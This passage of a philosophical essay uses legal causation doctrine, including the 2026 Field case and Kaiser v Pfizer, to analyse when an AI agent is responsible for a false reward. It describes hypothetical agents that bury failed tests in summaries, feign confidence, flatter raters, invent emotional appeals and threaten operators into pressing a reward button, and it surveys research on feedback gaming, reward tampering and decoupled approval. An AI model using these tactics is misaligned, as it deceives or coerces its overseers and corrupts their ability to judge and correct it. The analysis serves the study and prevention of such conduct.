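In April 2026 a different panel of judges reached the opposite result in the Court of Appeal's *Benjamin Luke Field v R*. They found no evidence that Farquhar thought he was in danger when he drank whisky, as he often did, or that he was counting on Field to rescue him. Field had deceived him, but the judges described the deception as the context in which he drank, and the trial judge had never asked the jurors whether it led him to drink. The judges held that *Kennedy*, the case of the prepared syringe, required them to quash the conviction.

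They added that if Field had secretly given Farquhar the sedative, intending him to drink on top of it and die, it would have been a straightforward case of murder. Farquhar would not have chosen to take the sedative, and his decision to drink would not have been fully informed, because the hidden drug would have made the whisky much more dangerous.

The prosecution took the case to the UK Supreme Court. The court's *R v Field* (2026) lists among the questions whether to reconsider *Kennedy*, and names three interveners, including Advocacy After Fatal Domestic Abuse. In December 2026 five justices held that the trial judge's directions were wrong in law and that there should be a retrial, according to LBC's *Church warden jailed over murder of retired teacher to face retrial*. Lord Leggatt said that "no-one supposes that intentions cause events in the physical world", and that somebody else's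 wish does not make a large amount of whisky any more likely to kill. Whether a drinker's decision is informed therefore does not depend on what the supplier intends.

The reasoning LBC reports concerns what Farquhar knew. Whether years of manipulation can make a decision unfree is a separate question, and it probably matters more in cases where abusers have driven people to suicide. The Court of Appeal mentioned prosecutions of such abusers when it explained why the Supreme Court should look at the case.

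### What a rater has to know

Under the 2021 reasoning, a rater would often have to know the agent's purpose as well as the state of the work. Suppose the intended standard requires every test to pass, but the agent leaves one failing because it predicts that this rater will let it through. The summary clearly reports the failure, and the rater decides it is too minor to matter. The rater would have been stricter if they had known about the prediction. By Lord Leggatt's reasoning, the approval is still informed, because the failed test is as serious as it would have been if the agent had run out of time.

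This is feedback gaming, which means getting good feedback by exploiting a rater's existing weaknesses in judgment without changing how they judge. The Supreme Court's approach attributes such approvals to the rater. *Novus Actus and Beyond* instead holds that someone who knowingly exploits another person's weakness stays responsible even if that person needed very little prompting. A developer could accept both views for different purposes, treating the rater's decision as informed while correcting an agent that chooses its faults based on who will be checking.

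Jeremy's 2021 argument suggests that a person counts as uninformed only if the missing fact bears on what they are deciding, which for a drinker is mostly the risk and for a rater is whether the work meets the standard. It isn't enough that the fact would have changed the decision. Raters might be stricter if they knew that a rival company had built the agent, or that it had spent only four seconds on the work, but neither fact makes the software any worse.

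The agent's purpose can bear on that too. An agent might ask for approval now and promise to repair the failing test overnight, with no process scheduled to do it. A rater who approves because of the promise is in the position of the weak swimmer, since what the rater will get depends on the agent's actual plan. Purpose also matters when it is part of what the rater is judging. A rater can't properly score whether an assistant's advice was sincere without knowing whether the assistant was steering the user towards a product. Neither case needs a separate rule about hidden purposes, because in both the rater doesn't know something that the right score depends on.

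### The misleading summary and the threatened press

The rater in the misleading-summary case is in much the same position as the nurse would have been if she had given the laudanum. The rater's approval is uninformed on the point they were meant to judge, so the agent remains a cause of the false reward.

A rater who could have opened the test log and did not is negligent, but under Moore's conditions a merely negligent act does not break the causal chain from the agent's act to the false reward. If the rater had already seen the failure in another window, the agent's misleading summary did not deceive them, and approving anyway was an informed choice. The agent still attempted a deception, which is worth correcting even though it did not cause the false reward.

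In the threatened press, it is hard to say how serious the threat has to be. English law accepts duress as a defence to a crime only when the threat is of death or serious injury, and a missing file is far less serious. But the legal standard is high because the defence excuses somebody who committed a crime, and the causal question is only whether the agent should share responsibility for the press. Williams's wording, which covers any intimidation or pressure that the first actor produced, fits that question better. If the file holds the accounts that the operator must submit that evening, most people would press. If it holds last year's lunch menus, the threat hardly explains the press, and the operator was probably looking for an excuse.

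The threat also ends once the operator has the file. If the operator could cancel the reward the next morning and doesn't, nobody is forcing that decision. The agent is still a cause of the press, but from that morning the operator shares responsibility for leaving the false reward in the record.

The exception is broader than its name suggests, because Lord Bingham's list of exceptions in *Kennedy*, which the Court of Appeal quoted in 2026, includes mistake as well as deception. If the agent sincerely but wrongly reports that every test passed, the rater is as uninformed as if the agent had lied, and the chain of causation is just as intact. The same is true if the report is accurate and the rater misreads it, and the report may still be a but-for cause of the approval.

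If the rater's decision was uninformed, responsibility for the false reward does not pass from the agent to the rater. But the agent's influence counts as reward tampering only if the agent also acted inappropriately, for example by lying or leaving out something significant.

### Selective reports, tone, appeals and flattery

Many ways of winning approval involve neither a false statement nor a threat. Philosophers usually use "manipulation" to mean influence somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle groups their accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

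On the bypassing account, a manipulator influences what people do without going through their own beliefs, desires and reasoning, as a subliminal advertisement is supposed to do. This fits some cases well, but it would leave out the misleading summary, because that rater reasons well from a false premise that the agent supplied.

Trickery accounts handle this better. In Noggle's version, the manipulator tries to give somebody a belief, desire or emotion that the manipulator considers faulty, such as fear of something the manipulator knows is harmless. Pressure accounts cover nagging, guilt and emotional blackmail, where the victim may see what is going on and give in anyway. Since trickery and pressure can each occur without the other, some philosophers accept both accounts and treat manipulation as a family of related wrongs.

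*A true but selective report* is the easiest case to classify, because when it is at fault, the fault is usually trickery. Every summary leaves things out, and an omission matters only when it leaves the reader with a false belief about something important. Suppose an agent writes that the login tests pass and does not mention that the search tests fail. That is enough for a rater who was asked to approve only the login page, but it misleads a rater who was asked to approve the whole site as much as an outright lie would. If the failure appears on page 40 of an attached log, the agent has technically disclosed it, but a busy rater will not find it, and it is hard to see why the agent should benefit from knowing that.

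*A confident tone* can amount to a false statement, because readers reasonably take firm wording as a sign that the writer has checked. If an agent calculates that a repair has a 55% chance of working but writes as though it were certain to work, the rater forms a false belief about how reliable the work is. An agent that is highly confident and wrong also leaves the rater uninformed, but it has made a mistake and hasn't misrepresented anything. A rater who can see all the evidence and simply gives way to a firm manner is in a different position. That rater knows what they are approving and has judged it badly, as often happens between colleagues.

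An *emotional appeal* can be true or false. Suppose an agent falsely tells an operator that the whole support team will lose their jobs unless the reward arrives tonight. The operator knows that the task is unfinished but takes pity on the team and gives the reward. The judge at Field's trial spoke of deception "as to the nature of the act encouraged", and by that standard the operator was not deceived, since they knew they were rewarding unfinished work. By Hart and Honoré's standard, a lie led the operator to give the reward, and it does not matter what the lie was about.

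Hart and Honoré seem to be right here. Someone who gives money to a stranger with an invented sick child knows exactly how much they are giving, but we would still say that the story got them to give it. Farquhar's case is different because nobody showed that he drank because of what Field had made him believe, whereas the operator pressed because of the invented job losses. If the job losses had been real, the operator would have been moved by a fact, and what the agent did would be wrong only on the pressure account, to a degree that depended on how insistent it had been.

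*Flattery* is the weakest candidate. An agent that opens its report by praising the rater's instructions has told the rater nothing about the work, and a rater who approves in a good mood still knows what they are approving. Insincere praise is open to objection on the trickery account, because the agent is trying to inflate the rater's opinion of themselves, but that opinion may not affect the decision. Praise is much more serious when it is the output being rated. If a user asks whether an essay is any good and the agent falsely says it is superb, the user's approval depends on a false answer to their question. Some of the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025 was probably of this sort.

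Most of these accounts were written with human manipulators in mind, and Noggle's depends on what the manipulator thinks is faulty. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) instead ask whether a system's training gave it an incentive to influence people in this way, whether it behaves as though it intends to (meaning that planning towards the effect would explain what it does), whether the people are unaware of how it is trying to change them, and whether the influence harms them. They treat a system as manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly, and they do not require harm.

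Any agent that trains on approvals has an incentive to win them, so the incentive criterion does little to distinguish these cases. Covertness distinguishes them better, because flattery and buried failures work best when nobody notices them, while the threat in the threatened press works only because the operator notices it. The threat is therefore not manipulation under these criteria, but it still falls within the manipulation exception, which also covers coercion.

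Intention is the hardest of the four to establish, since an agent may have picked up a flattering style just because flattering reports scored better. The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are people who don't care whether their influence helps others see good reasons. One can apply this view to an agent without deciding what it intended, by checking whether it reported accurately when inaccurate reports would have scored higher.

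### Doctors between a drug company and an insurer

Someone might accept all this for ordinary people but expect more of raters, because judging the work is their job. American courts faced a similar argument about doctors in a case over gabapentin, which Pfizer sold as Neurontin. US regulators had approved the drug for epilepsy and later for pain after shingles, but many doctors also prescribed it for bipolar disorder, migraine and other kinds of pain, as they were allowed to do. The health insurer Kaiser, which paid for many of these prescriptions, sued. It alleged that Pfizer and the drug's previous owner had promoted such uses through sales visits, sponsored medical education and favourable articles, while suppressing unfavourable results.

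In 2010 a jury in Boston found that Kaiser had lost about $47 million, and the award came to about $142 million because federal racketeering law triples damages. In April 2013 the Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld the award in *Kaiser v. Pfizer*.

Pfizer argued that the doctors had broken the chain of causation, since each had examined a patient, weighed the options and used their own professional judgement to write the prescription. The court rejected this argument because Pfizer's scheme depended on those prescriptions. Its marketing was meant to make doctors prescribe the drug, and it knew that insurers would pay for most of what they prescribed. Some doctors may have had other reasons for prescribing Neurontin, but the court thought that this affected how many prescriptions Pfizer should pay for, not whether its marketing had caused any.

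The reasoning fits the manipulation exception well. Training helps a doctor decide well when the facts are available, but it cannot supply a trial result that the company has withheld. The same is true of an expert rater who cannot see the test log. If the log is open on the rater's screen, expertise counts against the exception, because an expert is more likely to have understood it.

Pfizer also objected that Kaiser had not proved which individual doctors had relied on the misleading claims. Kaiser relied instead on a statistical analysis by its expert, the Harvard health economist Meredith Rosenthal. Using data on promotional spending and prescriptions, she ran a regression (a method for estimating how one quantity changes with another) to estimate how many prescriptions doctors would have written without the improper promotion. She attributed the difference between that number and the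 actual one to the marketing. The court accepted her analysis as evidence of causation that the jury could weigh alongside the other evidence.

Regressions of this kind can overstate the effect of promotion if a company spends most on it where demand is already rising, because some of those sales would have happened anyway. Other American judges have been less willing to hold companies responsible for prescriptions that doctors chose to write. In 2017 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit rejected a similar claim by insurers against Abbott over Depakote. Judge Easterbrook pointed out that some unapproved uses help patients and that some doctors would have prescribed the drug without any promotion, so tracing the insurers' losses through so many separate decisions was too uncertain.

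Unlike Kaiser, a developer can run the experiment. Suppose that 100 raters see a piece of work with a summary that leaves out a failed test, and 80 of them approve. Another 100, chosen at random from the same pool, see the same work with the failure named, and 50 approve. About 30 of the 80 approvals depended on the omission, assuming that naming the failure won nobody over. The other 50 or so would have happened anyway, perhaps because those raters thought the failure unimportant. The experiment doesn't show which raters were misled, so a developer who wants to take back the undeserved rewards still has to check the work.

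## The view that the decision is one more link in the chain

On what one could call the dependence view, the agent caused the reward if the operator's or rater's decision depended on the agent's act and the reward depended on that decision, however free, deliberate and informed the decision was. Neither Rosenthal's regression nor the experiment with two groups of raters examines how anyone decided, and on this view neither needs to.

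### The case that nothing breaks

On this view, when the operator pressed the button because the agent asked, the agent caused the reward, since the reward depended on the request. This holds even though the operator knew the task was unfinished and the agent made no threat. By the same reasoning, the agent also caused the reward when it threatened the operator and when it gave a misleading summary.

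The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more careful definition of when one particular event causes another. They describe a situation as a set of variables, with equations that give each variable's value from the values of others. In the version Halpern published in 2015, an event causes an outcome if both occurred, the outcome would have been different without the event, and no smaller part of the event would have been enough. When testing the second condition, one may hold other facts fixed as they actually were.

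A summary, a rater's decision and a reward form a very simple chain, for which Halpern's definition agrees with the but-for test. The two can differ when there is a backup, because Halpern's definition lets us hold some facts fixed. Suppose a colleague was ready to approve anything the rater turned down. The reward would then have arrived even if the agent had reported the failed test, so the omission fails the but-for test. But the colleague never stepped in. If we hold that fact fixed, an accurate summary would have led to a rejection and no reward, so the omission was a cause by Halpern's definition.

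Each event in a chain can depend on the one before it without the last depending on the first. For example, an odd formatting fault in an accurate summary might make the rater suspicious, so that she opens the test log, finds that everything passes, and approves the work. The fault caused her to check the log, and the check caused the approval, because once she was suspicious she would have rejected the work if she hadn't checked. Yet the fault did not cause the approval, because she would have approved a tidy summary straight away. Anyone applying the dependence view therefore has to ask whether the reward depended on what the agent did, not just whether each event depended on the one before.

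The best argument for the view may be that training on human feedback already assumes it. Developers reinforce whatever preceded an approval because they think the approval depended on it. If a free and informed approval broke the causal link between the work and the reward, the approval would be evidence only about the rater. The view also easily explains the case of the honest summary, which was a problem for Hart and Honoré. The agent did the work and reported it, the rater approved because of that, and so the agent caused its own reward. This explanation doesn't require a weaker relation, such as acting "in consequence of" what someone else did.

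### Moore against intervening causes

The seven conditions under which courts let a later act break the chain come from Moore, who was describing the courts' practice and does not think it corresponds to anything real. His *Causation and Responsibility* (2009) argues that much of the legal doctrine on causation, including the doctrine of intervening causes, is confused and incoherent. Beebee's *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation* (2013) sets out Moore's reasoning. The law treats causing a harm as a ground for liability, and Moore thinks such a ground should be an objective relation, which holds whether or not a judge would recognise it. If no good account of causation separates intervening causes from other causes, he thinks lawyers should not use the phrase to label conclusions they reached on grounds of policy. They should either change the doctrine or find an openly non-causal basis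 for liability. Moore finds no such account, and Beebee, who criticises a good deal else in the book, agrees with him about this.

Simester's *Causation in (Criminal) Law* (2017) quotes a related worry from the legal scholar D. M. Clarke. If calling somebody the cause of an injury already means they should be liable for it, then holding them liable because they caused it is "a mere tautology". The same worry applies to the repaired version of Hart and Honoré's rule, under which a rater's approval breaks the chain only if the reward was undeserved.

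Simester also thinks that "novus actus interveniens" is a misnomer and that many interventions leave the chain intact, but he does not go as far as Moore. He separates physical chain reactions, which he calls direct causation, from cases in which several such chains meet. In *Smith* (1959), a soldier stabbed another with a bayonet. People carrying the victim dropped him twice and a medical officer gave him the wrong treatment, but he was still bleeding from the wound when he died. Simester thinks the stabbing directly caused the death, and that no moral judgement is needed to establish this. In *Jordan* (1956), the wound had largely healed and the victim died of grossly mistaken treatment, so only an indirect connection could have made the attacker responsible. Simester holds that moral and legal argument helps to decide when an indirect connection counts. On his view, an agent that overwrites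 the stored number probably causes a false reward directly, while an agent that persuades an operator could at most cause one indirectly. The dependence view does not treat a causal chain differently because it passes through a brain.

Abolishing intervening causes also simplifies the treatment of people who help with crimes. If a gunman's free choice breaks the chain, someone who lures the victim into a dark alley does not cause the death. The law then needs separate accomplice rules to hold that person liable, and *Novus Actus and Beyond* describes those rules as bridging the gap left by the autonomy doctrine. Moore thinks there is often no gap for accomplices who act before the crime, because someone like the lurer contributes causally to the death, although usually less than the gunman. Like the lurer, an agent that asks for a reward it hasn't earned acts first and leaves the decisive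 step to someone else. Moore can say that both the agent and the operator caused the false reward, without first deciding which of them it should be attributed to.

Moore still has to explain why remote acts are not causes. Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may have been necessary for some shop to lose a customer today, but nobody would call it a cause. His answer is that causation weakens as it passes through more events, until too little is left to count. A voluntary act is one of those events and has no special power to stop the weakening. Beebee replies that nobody could count the events. A wedding includes an entrance, readings, hymns and vows, each hymn has verses, and there is no obvious place to stop dividing. People also speak of the effects of the Industrial Revolution on the present, and a New Zealand tribunal hears Maori claims about government policies going back to 1840. In Moore's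 example, a tram driver who speeds early in the journey reaches a certain spot just as a tree falls there, and Moore thinks the speeding is too remote to be a legal cause of the passenger's injury. Beebee doubts that any measure could let influence last for 170 years and also let it run out within one tram journey. Alexander (2011), in *Michael Moore and the Mysteries of Causation in the Law*, also concludes that Moore's graded notion of causation has counterintuitive results.

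Beebee's objection still applies to a training system that logs events, because the number of log entries between a message and a reward depends on how much detail the engineers chose to record. The agent's influence on the rater is the same whether the system logs an approval in one line or forty.

Simester has a more helpful picture of how influence fades. If I drop a ping-pong ball into a turbulent stream, I can choose which side it starts on, and for a moment my choice settles where it is. By the time the stream divides, so many other currents have acted on the ball that my choice doesn't affect which channel it enters. Influence in this sense is the difference a choice makes, and a developer can estimate it without counting events. Suppose a summary raises the approval rate by 50 percentage points among raters who score the work at once, but by only 2 points among raters who score it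 after reading a hundred others. Then most of its influence has faded for the second group, however many events the logs record.

### The probability of necessity

It is often hard to prove what would have happened otherwise in a single case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore imagines that somebody destroys a tug's life preserver and a crewman then drowns. We may never know whether anyone would have thought to throw the life preserver, and thrown it in time and far enough. A developer faces the same problem when a single rater approves a misleading summary. With many raters, however, the developer can estimate the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an outcome that occurred would not have occurred without the act.

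Take the experiment with two groups of raters again, but suppose that 60 of 100 approve after the misleading summary and 10 of another 100 after an accurate one, which names the failed test. For an approval picked at random from the 60, the probability of necessity is

(0.6 − 0.1) / 0.6 ≈ 0.83.

The calculation assumes the two groups are comparable, which the developer can arrange by assigning raters at random. Suppose instead that the misleading summary had gone to novices and the accurate one to senior staff. If 30 of the 100 novices would have approved an accurate summary, the true figure is (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 0.5, and the comparison with senior staff exaggerates the effect of the omission.

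The figure of 0.83 also assumes that no rater would approve only the accurate version. Some might, perhaps because they distrust a report with no problems in it. If 4 of the 10 who approved the accurate summary would have rejected the other one, then only 6 raters in a hundred would approve both versions, so 54 of the 60 approvals depended on the omission and the probability of necessity is 0.9. If all 10 would have rejected the other one, it is 1. So 0.83 is the smallest value that fits the two approval rates, and it is too low when this assumption fails.

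The result also depends on what replaces the misleading summary. Moore points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the but-for test removes the defendant's act without specifying what to imagine instead. If the agent had sent no summary, raters might have opened the log themselves, or guessed. Suppose that 25 in 100 would then have approved. The probability of necessity would be (0.6 − 0.25) / 0.6, or about 0.58. Some courts avoid the problem by removing only what made the act wrongful. For the misleading summary, that means restoring the missing sentence and keeping the rest, so an accurate summary is the right comparison.

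A figure of 0.83 would be enough for a civil court to find that an approval more likely than not depended on the omission, though it would leave room for reasonable doubt. But the calculation does not take into account whether the raters were free or informed. If 60 of 100 operators press a reward button when an agent asks them to, and 10 of 100 press it unasked, the result is again 0.83. Hart and Honoré would attribute the approvals to the agent and the presses to the operators. The dependence view treats the two cases alike, and a defender will call this a merit because the agent made the same difference to the outcome in both.

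Williams would still say that such numbers don't settle whose act the press was. The defender can reply that developers reinforce or discourage acts to change what happens, so they need to know what the press depended on.

### Drawing the rater into a diagram

The probability of necessity concerns approvals that have already happened, but developers also want to know in advance which influences an agent could benefit from. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* uses causal influence diagrams to identify them. A diagram for the misleading summary takes a few steps to build.

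- Draw a square for the agent's decision, which is what to write in the summary.
- Draw a circle for each relevant event that the agent does not directly decide. Here these are the test results and the rater's judgement.
- Draw a diamond for the reward, which is what the agent is built to increase.
- Add a solid arrow wherever one thing may affect another. One runs from the summary to the judgement, and one from the judgement to the reward.
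- Add a dotted arrow for what the agent knows when it decides. It runs from the test results to the summary, because the agent has seen the results before it writes.

The arrows must never form a loop. Adding probabilities to the picture turns it into a prediction. Suppose an approval is worth 1 and a rejection 0, and the rater approves with probability 0.6 after a misleading summary and 0.1 after an accurate one. The agent's expected reward is then 0.6 if it leaves out the failure and 0.1 if it reports the failure, so an agent that maximises reward leaves it out.

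The paper calls a means of obtaining reward an instrumental goal. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if the agent can cause the event and the event in turn increases the reward that the agent observes. The rater's approval of the unfinished work meets both conditions. In a diagram, an event can meet them only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its reward, as the rater's judgement does. The diagram would use the same circle for a sensor or a script in the rater's position.

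The paper warns that a path shows only possible influence. The arrow from the summary to the judgement means that the judgement can depend on the summary. If this rater never reads summaries, the probability of approval is the same whatever the agent writes, and the agent gains nothing by leaving out the failure, yet the diagram is unchanged. A diagram can therefore rule out an instrumental goal but not establish one. If a script ran the tests and set the reward without reading the summary, there would be no path from the summary to the reward, and the reward would give the agent no reason to word the summary one way rather than another.

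The diagrams also mark a difference between asking people questions and winning their approval. Suppose that before it starts, an agent asks the rater which tests matter most. The rater's answer affects the reward only by changing what the agent then does. Where every path from an event to the reward runs through the agent's own later acts, the agent's only reason to influence the event is to make it more informative, so here it gains from a truthful answer and not from a convenient one. The rater's final judgement is different because it leads to the reward directly. (An agent can still seek information badly, and the paper gives the example of one that forcefully interrogates its user.)

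A post for the Causal Incentives Working Group by Ward, Everitt and colleagues applies the diagrams to human feedback. In one of its examples, a person gives good feedback to a credible-sounding summary that misses key points. The person has to observe the agent's behaviour to evaluate it, so a developer who wants human feedback cannot delete the arrow from the behaviour to the person. The post discusses giving the person a helper agent that points out inaccuracies and attempts at manipulation. This may make deception harder, but the person is still on the path to the reward, and the learning agent now has an incentive to deceive the helper too.

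### Earning approval and corrupting it

The dependence view faces a serious objection because nobody can remove the agent's influence on the rater's decision. An honest summary also affects the reward through that decision. Suppose that 90 of 100 raters approve finished work when it comes with an accurate summary, and 30 of 100 approve the same work without one, because they can't tell what the agent has done. The probability of necessity, meaning the chance that an approval given with the summary would not have been given without it, is (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.9, or about 0.67. The agent has an instrumental goal to win the rater's approval here, just as it does when it hides a failed test, and here the developer wants it to have that goal. Dependence therefore cannot distinguish earning approval from corrupting it.

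A defender could answer that the outcome to be explained is a corrupted reward, and the reward for the honest summary is not corrupted. This is true, but it only helps with agents whose work deserved approval. The reward in the independent press is false, and if the operator opened the console that evening only because of the agent's routine message, the reward depended on that message as much as the reward in the threatened press depended on the threat. Or suppose that an agent plainly reports a failed test, and a rater approves the work because they admire the agent's candour. The reward is false and depends on the candour, so a developer who penalised whatever the false reward depended on would train the agent to be less candid.

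### The conditions under which feedback was meant to count

The reply in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* begins by granting that an ordinary model of states, actions and rewards does not contain enough information to identify tampering, so one must add what the people who set up the reward were relying on. They assume, often without saying so, that certain conditions will hold, and they hope that the reward the agent receives will then come to match the intended one. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by making some of those conditions fail.

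The paper illustrates this with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The agent's reward at any moment is

(diamond setting × diamonds in the goal) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal).

The designers want diamonds, but the settings at first wrongly reward rocks. A user stands on one square, and if the agent visits the user, the settings change to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent can also change the settings itself by stepping on two other squares. The designers require that the agent neither walk around the user nor step on those squares. An agent that simply maximises its reward sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks as well as diamonds.

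The condition about the user shows how much the designers' assumptions affect what counts as tampering. An agent can break it by taking another route, without touching the settings or influencing the user. Walking past somebody is not normally an offence, and it counts as tampering in this world only because the designers expected the agent and the user to meet.

The paper treats influence on the reward function's input in a similar way. If a robot's reward depends on a camera, the designers intended the picture to change when the robot turns its head, but not when it tapes a picture of a diamond to the lens. A summary likewise always changes what a rater sees. The developer expects agents to choose their own wording and leave out trivial details, but not to leave out a failed test when the rater's job is to check that every test passes, so only the misleading summary falls outside the intended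 range. In the threatened press, the agent breaks a condition that most developers would take for granted, that operators lose nothing by refusing.

Whether a false reward depended on an agent's act is then a separate question from whether the agent tampered. The agent that sent the routine log message may have been a cause of the false reward, but it did not make any of the developer's conditions fail, so it did not tamper. A developer could reasonably leave that agent alone and look into why the operator was falsifying figures. The same goes for the agent whose candour charmed its rater.

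### Paying only for the part that was earned

Researchers can also try to separate earned approval from influence during training. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) had their agent pick two actions independently at each step, using the same rule. The agent carried out one and asked its supervisor to score the other, and training adjusted the agent according to that score.

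To see why this helps, suppose that a plain report deserves a score of 5 and a flattering one deserves 3, but that reading flattery makes the supervisor add 4 points to whatever they score next. Under ordinary training the flattering report gets 7 and the plain one gets 5, so the agent learns to flatter. Now suppose the agent sends one report and asks about another. If the report it sends is flattering, the extra 4 points go to whichever report it asked about. If it sends a flattering report half the time, both kinds of report gain 2 points on average, so plain reports average 7 and flattering ones 5. The plain report stays 2 points ahead however often the agent flatters, so training favours it.

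Uesato and colleagues also tested decoupling in simulated three-dimensional rooms where agents could tamper with their feedback. The standard agents tampered and the decoupled ones did not. The mathematical argument for decoupling, however, assumes that the corruption adds the same amount to every score, whichever action the agent asks about. An improvement in the supervisor's mood may come fairly close to meeting this assumption. The misleading summary does not, because leaving out a failed test raises the score of only one piece of work. Asking for approval in advance does not help either if the agent describes its proposal misleadingly. Decoupling therefore removes the reward for making the supervisor more lenient in general, but the agent can still gain by misreporting the work being judged.

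### Gaming or tampering

Researchers disagree about whether to call such cases tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes influencing the process that produces the reward from gaming, which exploits a fault in that process without changing it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, and some of the chatbots learned to deceive users, for instance by claiming that a failed booking had gone through. In a note on terminology, they call this feedback gaming and would reserve "tampering" for deeper, longer-lasting manipulation, such as changing what a person prefers or values. The chatbots exploited faults in the simulated users' judgment without changing how the users judged.

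According to the note, one could also describe the same behaviour mathematically as a change to the user's reward function. Elsewhere in their paper, Williams and colleagues say the drive to influence human feedback can be seen as an expression of "feedback tampering". The older terms also overlap somewhat. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes tampering from gaming in its introduction, but later describes tampering with the reward function's input as one variety of gaming, in which false input fools the function.

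The misleading summary is hard to classify because of the rater's role. If the rater serves as the reward function, the agent has left that function unchanged and given it doctored input. Williams and colleagues would presumably call this gaming, since it closely resembles the false claim about a booking. In the older terminology it is input tampering, which also counts as gaming.

I think the distinction that Williams and colleagues want is worth keeping, because it affects what a developer can do next. A rater misled by a summary still has sound standards, so she will correct the score if the developer shows her the test log. If months of dealing with an agent have persuaded a rater that failed tests don't matter, she will look at the same log and approve again. The formal work on reward tampering contains a similar distinction. A reward function that can see the agent's whole history could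 withhold reward if the agent tampers with the function's input, but once the agent has replaced the function, the original can no longer penalize it.

Developers can check which situation they are in by giving the same rater all the facts and asking her to score again. If she corrects her score, the agent had deceived her without changing how she judges. If she doesn't, either the agent has changed her standards or she was lenient from the start. Her scores from before she met the agent should help developers tell which.

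But "gaming" in this broad sense covers two kinds of conduct that a developer may want to treat differently. One agent lies about a booking, and another openly reports a fault, having predicted that this rater would let it through. Both exploit a weakness without changing the person's standards, but only the agent that lied caused a condition about the rater's information to fail. Reserving "gaming" for the agent that exploited leniency while reporting everything, and counting the lie as feedback tampering, would separate honest from dishonest influence, though it would depart from Williams and colleagues' usage.

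### Whether the reply relies on freedom and information after all

The reply to the objection relied on conditions under which feedback was meant to count, and a developer who works with people has to write those conditions down. The obvious ones are that the rater has accurate information about the work, that nobody is pressuring her, and that she applies the intended standard. The first two are very close to Hart and Honoré's requirement that a decision be informed and free, so the reply seems to bring back the notions that the dependence view was supposed to avoid.

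Even the formal proposals depend on the designer's judgment. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that pursues the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. The paper suggests that this function may be a good indication of what a "non-manipulated user" wants, which assumes that the designer can already tell which policies would not manipulate anybody. Ward and colleagues discuss an objective that scores the agent by the feedback of a hypothetical user whose preferences it has not influenced. This removes the incentive to change what people want, but it would not catch a misleading summary, because a rater with uninfluenced preferences would approve that too. To catch it, the designer would have to imagine a rater who was also properly informed.

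If the conditions use the same notions, they have the same difficulties. *Novus Actus and Beyond* quotes the criminal lawyer Stuckenberg, who complains that "voluntariness" is easy to stretch too far, for example when lawyers treat a rescuer as acting involuntarily because of a moral obligation to help. A developer faces a similar problem with a rater who must get through 200 summaries before going home. The developer could say that she approves freely, because nobody would punish her for rejecting one, or that the quota leaves her no real choice. The dependence view doesn't help to decide between these descriptions.

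Hart and Honoré, however, use these notions to find the point at which the first actor's responsibility stops, whereas the reply to the objection uses them only to judge whether the agent's influence was proper, since dependence runs all the way through the decision. This makes it easier to hold two parties responsible at once. *Novus Actus and Beyond* observes that when a doctor's negligent treatment kills a victim of an attack, English courts may treat the attacker as a cause of the death while the doctor remains a potentially criminal cause too. It finds this hard to reconcile with the idea that responsibility rests with whoever made the last free choice. The dependence view avoids this difficulty, and it likewise allows a developer to correct an agent for a misleading summary and also retrain the rater who skipped the log.

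Developers can also choose conditions that don't depend on whether anyone decided freely. In the grid world, the conditions were about squares. A company could rule that agents must never mention the reward to an operator. The agent in the requested press case would then be tampering, even though its operator knew the facts and could have refused. Rules like this are much easier to apply than a test of whether somebody decided freely, because a program can search an agent's messages for any mention of the reward.

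An agent can follow the letter of these rules and still leave the rater uninformed. Suppose a rule requires every summary to disclose all failed tests on its first page, so that no agent can bury one in an attachment. The agent can still describe a failure there in terms that only a specialist would understand. A rule that covered every such move would have to require that the rater be able to find the failure and understand what it means, which is almost the same as requiring that her decision be informed.

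## The view that the agent's share depends on how hard it pushed and what it aimed at

Hart and Honoré ask whether a person's decision broke the causal chain, and defenders of the dependence view ask whether the reward depended on the agent's act. On either approach, the agent either caused the false reward or didn't. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in an early discussion of Hart and Honoré's work, argued that responsibility for what another person does comes in degrees. An agent's share of responsibility would then depend on how hard it pushed the person and what it was trying to bring about.

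### Light and heavy triggers

*Novus Actus and Beyond* builds its own theory on Feinberg's reply. Feinberg observes that people often set off one another's actions, sometimes on purpose and sometimes without noticing, and he compares this to pulling a trigger, which may take a light pull or a hard one. If a rater who approves nearly everything approves a piece of work because the agent opened with a friendly greeting, the pull was light. Her disposition explains most of the approval, which is her own act. If an agent gets a false reward out of a scrupulous operator only after weeks of threats, the pull was hard, and giving the reward is the agent's act as well as the operator's, although the operator still decided to give it.

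This differs from measuring dependence. Suppose that none of 100 operators presses the button unprompted, 2 press it after a friendly greeting, and 70 press it after a threat. The probability of necessity is 1 in both cases, since (0.02 − 0) / 0.02 and (0.7 − 0) / 0.7 both equal 1, so every press depended on the agent's message. But 98 operators read the greeting and did nothing, so the other two pressed mostly because of something about them, while the threat moved most of the people who received it. On Feinberg's view, the agent's share is small for the greeting and large for the threat.

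Feinberg also held that the more expectable a person's response is, the less likely it is to break the causal chain, whether or not the response is voluntary. *Novus Actus and Beyond* counts a response as expectable if it is what people generally do, or if it is odd but the first actor had special reason to expect it from this person. Feinberg can agree with Williams that a predictable choice is still a choice, because Feinberg's question is whether the choice is also somebody else's doing.

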